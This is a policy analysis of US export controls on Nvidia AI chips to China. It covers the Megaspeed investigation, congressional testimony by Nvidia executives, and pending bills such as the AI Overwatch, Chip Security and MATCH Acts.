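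BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Nvidia could generally sell to a Singaporean company without a licence unless the buyer's parent was in China, so a listing was the most direct way for BIS to control the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State and Defense had favoured a listing for months (Broadband Breakfast, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Former BIS official Stephen Wilcox told Newsweek that Commerce would not normally disregard such advice (Mollman, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, 2026).

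The criminal case may have given Commerce a reason to wait, since prosecutors often prefer not to alert a suspect. But Megaspeed already knew about the investigation, because American officials had visited its premises and questioned its chief executive.

Bessent's account also raises a question about the other departments. The End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs, decides who goes on the Entity List. Its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. A majority can add a company, so three departments in favour could have outvoted Commerce if Treasury was taking part. Either they never forced a vote or something prevented one. In 2023, McCaul and Gallagher asked whether any committee member had formally objected to the SMIC policy. Answering the same question about Megaspeed would help show whether Commerce alone was responsible for the delay.

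Cotton's letter had led to no listing in 13 months. The listing came about two weeks after the affair became public and ten days after Bessent blamed Commerce on the record. Press coverage and a quarrel inside the cabinet seem to have prompted it.

House Democrats have asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept Megaspeed off the list to protect his former firm's investment in Nvidia. Their letter of 17 November questioned Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm Lutnick ran before joining the government (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). Lutnick transferred his stake to trusts for his children, and the firm still held hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock when the affair emerged. The Democrats acknowledged that they were relying on media reports. A White House official told Newsweek that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

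### The interviews of Jensen Huang and Tim Teter

The two House committees questioned Jensen Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the next day. Both men testified under oath behind closed doors. The Republican majority published "takeaways" on the evening of each interview. The committees' chairmen released Huang's full transcript on 4 December (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026) and Teter's on 7 December (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026).

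The delay mattered because the early accounts were selective. In a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP on 2 December, Moolenaar said that Nvidia had made a "secret agreement" with the Chinese Communist Party not to bring critical technology to the United States. But according to the transcript, Nvidia agreed to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel so that Chinese regulators would approve its purchase of the Israeli company in 2020. Teter testified that Nvidia had planned to keep them there anyway, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). Nvidia had not published the condition, but it may not have changed the company's plans.

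Huang said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. He repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He did not deny that chip smuggling occurs and called it a "complex problem". In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted.

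Teter and Huang contradicted each other about when Huang learned that Nvidia had blocked sales to Megaspeed. Teter said he told Huang "right away", while Huang said he learned "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

The date of the block is disputed. Teter, the Nvidia lawyer who says he ordered it, placed it in October 2025, while Commerce and Justice gave the date as June in their joint statement. If Teter is right, Nvidia remained free to sell to Megaspeed for about four months after BIS inspected the company. The practical difference may be small, since Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer, according to the report Cotton relied on. But Commerce had cited the June date in defence of its handling of the case.

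Teter said Nvidia did not begin checking where its chips were after delivery until 2025. The Malaysian government stopped it from visiting one site, and he then ordered the block on Megaspeed. He could not remember how many servers were still unaccounted for. He also said Nvidia might not have told the equipment makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. If it did not, Megaspeed could have kept buying Nvidia chips inside another company's servers.

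The testimony from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, that mattered most for BIS concerned the H200, a chip Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell to approved Chinese customers. In early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter proposed national-security conditions for the sales. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, combined the companies' edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US departments. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

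The committee wrote in a heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, but its summary gives no example of an edit that BIS accepted. Regulators commonly ask companies whether a draft rule is workable. These conditions, however, were supposed to protect the United States against misuse by the companies editing them, and the supplier negotiating for those companies stood to profit from the sales. Comparing Kessler's draft with the final conditions would show how much influence the buyers had.

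Teter also confirmed that Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix, which Brian Mast calls suspected smuggling fronts, as intermediaries for H200 sales. When asked about the smuggling reports, Teter questioned whether diversion within China mattered. It matters to BIS because a chip approved for an internet company could end up in a military laboratory.

Teter was more critical of the administration's expectation that Nvidia hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. He said Nvidia refused to pay on the few chips it shipped because no law provided for the payment and ECRA forbids charging a fee for a licence (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). The White House had sent Teter's lawyers instructions about executive privilege before the interview, but he said the instructions had not limited his answers.

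### The dispute over Jeffrey Kessler

Mast now directs his main accusation at Kessler. In an interview for *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), he said Kessler had "outsourced" his oversight to Nvidia and "did everything that he could" to help it evade export controls.

The evidence includes conversations in 2025 about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives met her and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss it. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was happening. By his account, he spoke to Alice Huang and Megaspeed's lawyer, then to Kessler, who directed him to the relevant enforcement officials. Those officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. Teter said he had been acting in Nvidia's interests, but conceded that Jensen Huang might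 have wanted him to make the approach as a favour to Alice Huang.

A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand and had told his investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book". The two accounts differ less than they appear to, since Kessler could have pointed Teter to the right office without authorising him to ask about the case. Even so, a lawyer who invokes the head of the agency puts investigators in an awkward position. By Teter's own account, the investigators resisted, which is some evidence against Mast's claim that Kessler's BIS was doing Nvidia's bidding.

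It is harder to tell whether the contact slowed the investigation. The Justice Department took over the case after Teter's intervention. Caputo and Curi date the transfer to late 2025, while the joint statement says only that it came after the June inspection. BIS would normally refer a case to prosecutors if it suspected a serious crime, so the transfer could have been an escalation. Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lutnick on 19 November whether BIS had suspended its own work and why the case had moved to Justice. They also asked whether Nvidia had received confidential information and whether any officials had raised concerns about Kessler's role.

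Commerce rejected Mast's accusations. It said Kessler had made export controls "stronger than ever before" and that penalties had reached $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million the year before. It added that over 300 people and five companies had faced charges for breaking export rules, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026).

The joint statement's claim of an "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration" holds only if 2024 is representative of all four years, and 2024 is a flattering comparison. BIS's April 2023 penalty against Seagate alone was $300 million, nearly as much as the total for 2025. Total penalties are also weak evidence of whether Kessler favoured one company.

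Kessler does not appear to have testified in the inquiry, on 3 December or since. On 8 December Mollman reported that Mast still had questions for Kessler, and Wilcox was suggesting that Congress subpoena him and other senior Commerce officials. Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

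## Turning the findings into law

Michael McCaul's 2023 review argued that no administration could make full use of export controls "without Congressional action", as quoted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. But Baker McKenzie noted that the review proposed no bill. It made about a dozen recommendations, some to BIS and some to Congress. Three years later, BIS and Congress have carried out few of them in full.

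McCaul wanted the Entity List to cover listed companies' subsidiaries automatically, or at least those they own 50 per cent or more of, as the Treasury does with its sanctions. BIS issued such a rule in September 2025, but six weeks later suspended it for a year under a trade truce with China. McCaul also wanted Congress to replace the requirement that prosecutors prove a violation was knowing and wilful. That proposal appears to have made no progress. Baker McKenzie doubted that the requirement was much of an obstacle, since the Justice Department regularly wins convictions for export violations.

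Two other recommendations appear in narrower form in the AI Overwatch Act, which Congress may pass this month. McCaul wanted BIS to refuse all exports to China of items controlled for national security, while the bill would require it to refuse only exports of the most powerful AI chips. He also wanted the interdepartmental Operating Committee to settle disputed licences by majority vote, instead of leaving them to its Commerce chair. The Senate text requires a majority vote of the committee only before BIS changes the bill's technical thresholds.

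### A yearly report on licences

Congress has enacted one remedy so far, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which addresses secrecy. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, sponsored it. The House passed it by voice vote in May 2025 and the Senate passed it unanimously in July, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025). Trump signed it on 19 August.

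BIS must now report every year to the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee on applications to supply organisations that are on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users and are in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For each application, the report must give the exporter, the item, the buyer and its location, the estimated value, the filing date and the decision. It must also give the date, place and result of each end-use check. The first report was due by 19 August 2026.

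This is close to what McCaul requested in November 2020, although he wanted the data quarterly and asked which departments BIS had consulted. The law does not require BIS to name those departments, so a committee cannot learn from the report whether the Pentagon objected to a sale. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already request everything in the report. BIS now has to send the data without being asked, which should prevent another 20-month wait. The law also exempts the totals from confidentiality, so a chair can publish them without a committee vote.

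The report will omit some of the cases that now worry the committees most. The law does not cover a buyer that appears only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so BIS does not have to report licences to sell it H200 chips. The law also would not have revealed the sales to Megaspeed, because Singapore is not under an arms embargo.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The House first tried to tighten licensing through the budget. In July 2024 its Appropriations Committee called on BIS to rescind every licence to sell to Huawei, SMIC or their subsidiaries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Wants to Revoke Export Licenses for Huawei, SMIC*. The committee also wanted a briefing within 60 days on Huawei's remaining licences and on whether they gave their holders "an effective monopoly". These demands were in the report accompanying the fiscal 2025 spending bill. Agencies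 usually take such reports seriously, but they are not law, and Congress never enacted the bill.

The AI Overwatch Act, which Brian Mast introduced in the House, would bind BIS. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version on 30 April.

Both versions divide AI chips into two groups, mainly by "total processing performance". This is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 2,250 trillion, for a score of 36,000. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, sets the threshold at 21,000. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a data-centre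 chip at or above that score if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, was based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba.

BIS would also have to refuse licences for any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scored 4,800 or more. Otherwise Nvidia could design a new chip to score just under 21,000, as it had designed the H20 to fall under an earlier limit.

For older and weaker chips such as the H200, BIS would send Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving a sale. BIS would have to certify, among other things, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers or erode the US lead in computing power. It would also have to certify that the US government had no information that the buyer had ever supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance work. BIS could hardly certify that for Tencent or Alibaba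 while both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so for them the Senate bill as introduced came close to banning the H200 as well.

Mast's version relies more on Congress. During the 30 days, Congress could block a sale by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. This procedure is modeled on the law on arms sales. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that law, none of which stopped a sale. The President can veto a resolution, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Khawam thinks the arms law works mainly because the State Department consults committees informally beforehand and usually holds back a sale when a chair or ranking member objects.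 BIS has no such custom, and the administration opposed the bill's purpose.

Banks had to accept weaker terms to get the AI OVERWATCH Act into the annual defence bill. The House committee had approved a ban on Blackwell sales of at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). By July the ban was down to 18 months. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, describes a narrower certification for weaker chips, that a sale would not "violate existing end user or use controls". BIS could make that certification for any sale its own rules allowed. Banks's list of main provisions also omits a clause in the April text that would have cancelled all existing licences for these chips, potentially including those for the nearly 880,000 that BIS had approved by May.

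The bill would also relax some controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, highlights faster exports to allies for trusted American companies. Under the April text, a trusted company could send chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence.

### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

To address weak inspections in China, McCaul proposed renegotiating the 2004 agreement that governs them, or restricting exports further if Beijing refused. The Chip Security Act would instead make exporters help prove where their chips are. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version of the Act as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. The House Rules Committee published his text as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

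Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report on the available methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force. The rules would cover AI chips for data centres outside the United States. Companies could comply through regular on-site inventories, or through signed statements from a reliable company that keeps continuous control of the chips.

Officials could also use "ping-based" checks, in which a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method can show that a chip is still near Kuala Lumpur without giving its exact position. A chip that is switched off or still in its box cannot reply, so officials would need an inventory to find out what had happened to it.

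Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require new hardware, a remote "kill switch" or anything else that could hinder a chip's performance. Commerce could waive the rules, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found that they unduly burdened American companies and that its other powers could not deal with competition from unregulated foreign chips. Nvidia has already taken a step towards the proposed rules, saying on 30 November that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install tracking software that US officials could use for audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

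Chips already abroad are a harder problem because the requirement applies when a product is exported or transferred. It would not automatically cover the billions of dollars' worth of chips that Megaspeed had already bought.

### Chipmaking tools and rented chips

A location check also cannot stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. McCaul and Mike Gallagher asked BIS to close this gap in 2023. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026. The act would extend ECRA, which was written for transfers of goods and technology, to the use of controlled chips over a network. The Senate has not passed it, but Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, has backed language on remote access for the defence bill's version of the AI Overwatch Act.

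Commerce acted first, issuing a rule on 16 November 2026 to block Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely. John Moolenaar called it "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule came three years after the committees' request and about a week after the Megaspeed affair became public. Legislation would still matter, because Commerce can withdraw a rule as easily as it issued it, and a statute would remove doubt about whether renting out a chip counts as an export.

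The MATCH Act addresses chipmaking tools, particularly the looser Japanese and Dutch rules that the Select Committee criticised in 2025. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with Washington's. If they did not, the United States would itself restrict sales by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. The bill also covers maintenance, without which a Chinese plant would struggle to keep its machines running. Faisal reports that negotiators softened this part so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban.

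Americans for Responsible Innovation supports all three bills. Writing for the group in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco explains that this bill is connected to the other two because controls on American chips lose much of their value if China can buy the tools to make its own advanced chips.

### BIS's budget, staff and place in government

These bills would give BIS more certifications to write, tracking data to read and foreign companies to police. Congress has not always been willing to fund such work. The spending bill that accompanied the 2024 demand on Huawei and SMIC licences offered BIS $186.7 million, $4.3 million less than the year before and $36.7 million less than BIS had requested. The same committee asked BIS what it would need to replace its "dilapidated" computer systems.

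McCaul proposed letting BIS charge for some licences and spend the money on enforcement. Congress would have to amend ECRA, which forbids such fees. Fees would give BIS steadier funding but would also make part of its budget depend on companies continuing to apply. McCaul also wanted BIS to hire more people who know relevant languages.

The most drastic idea was to take export controls away from Commerce. In January 2023 McCaul's staff were considering moving them to the Pentagon or another department, according to C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023). His review instead recommended giving other departments more power within the existing process, including mandatory referral of applications that concern them. That would be much less disruptive, and it would address sales that those departments never see. It would not help where they agree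 with Commerce, as the Pentagon did in the Xinjiang case.

### The route through the defence bill

Banks had tried to use the defence bill before. In 2025 the Senate included his GAIN AI Act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The measure would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The final NDAA left it out, MeriTalk reported at the time, after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

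In July 2026 senior senators put the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts into the manager's amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA, a package of changes that the bill's leaders assemble before debate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three, according to *Tech* (2026), a news story that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted. On 14 July Banks announced that he had "secured" his bill's inclusion. The same day, Democrats voted against opening debate on the NDAA because of its cost and the war with Iran.

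By mid-October the full House had passed its NDAA, but the Senate's version had not moved beyond the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The manager's amendment was still a proposal in November (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). The bills' fate therefore depended on private negotiations between House and Senate leaders over a final text.

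Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had strong influence over those talks because his committee is responsible for export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The leaders had not released a final text by 4 December but were expected to within days. Both chambers must then pass the bill and Trump must sign it. If that does not happen before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

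### Two sales, before and after

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. Today it must apply to BIS and certify, among other things, that the customer screens its own users to keep out the Chinese military. Nvidia's total shipments of the chip to China must not exceed half its US sales. If it meets the conditions, BIS and the other departments review the application case by case, and the government collects 25 per cent on the sale. Congress may not be told about any of this unless a chair or ranking member asks.

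Under the July version of the AI Overwatch Act, BIS would also have to give Congress its certifications before approving the licence. By Faisal's account, Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale, though it would probably need enough votes to override a veto. If the sale went ahead, the Chip Security Act would require a way to confirm where the 10,000 chips were. A sale the administration favoured would probably still go through, but later and under more scrutiny.

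BIS would almost certainly refuse to license 10,000 Blackwell chips today, but the administration could change that policy as quickly as it changed its policy on the H200. The bill would require BIS to refuse for 18 months, whatever the President wanted. The ban would not apply if the buyer were a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent, and the location check would then be the main new protection against smuggling.

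### The dispute over statutory limits

Nvidia has the most obvious reason to object. Khawam estimates that a ban on new generations of chips would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep measures that could harm the AI chip industry out of the defence bill. Jensen Huang opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January. When Huang appeared before Scott's committee on 3 December, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against him and asked why Huang was "now" in favour.

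David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued more broadly that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Supporters of the bill reply that China cannot make enough chips for Huawei to replace American suppliers. Khawam estimates that the January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips of the H200's class, about twice what Chinese plants were expected to produce in 2026. In the short run, most of those chips would add to China's supply.

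Sacks's argument holds in the long run only if China puts less effort into its own chips when it can buy American ones. Beijing's behaviour suggests it would not. It told companies to avoid the H20 and has reportedly made some buyers of foreign chips purchase Chinese ones as well. This also weakens Nvidia's complaint about lost sales, because Beijing was already limiting them. The April text would require the administration to study whether access to American chips slows Chinese production, as part of a national AI strategy due to Congress.

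Beijing objects to all three bills. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The warning is most persuasive against the MATCH Act, because companies in allied countries would bear much of the cost. ASML, for example, expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

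The administration also wants to keep its freedom to bargain. It banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later, treating chip controls partly as something to trade. When a social media post called the AI Overwatch Act an attack on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." Mast answered the bill's critics by accusing Nvidia of fighting to arm "Chinese military companies", which does not address the point about negotiations. Khawam gives a better answer on the law, pointing out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and that the President controls exports under statutes Congress wrote.

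Khawam is less sure that a flat ban is wise, because it can outlast the reasons for it. Congress set a precedent with commercial satellites, which it moved from Commerce's control to the State Department's stricter regime in the fiscal 1999 NDAA and did not let the President move back until the fiscal 2013 NDAA. The 18-month limit on the Blackwell ban largely meets this objection, but it has a drawback for the sponsors. If the ban takes effect in December 2026, it will expire in June 2028, leaving Trump about seven months in office when he could offer Blackwell chips to Beijing.
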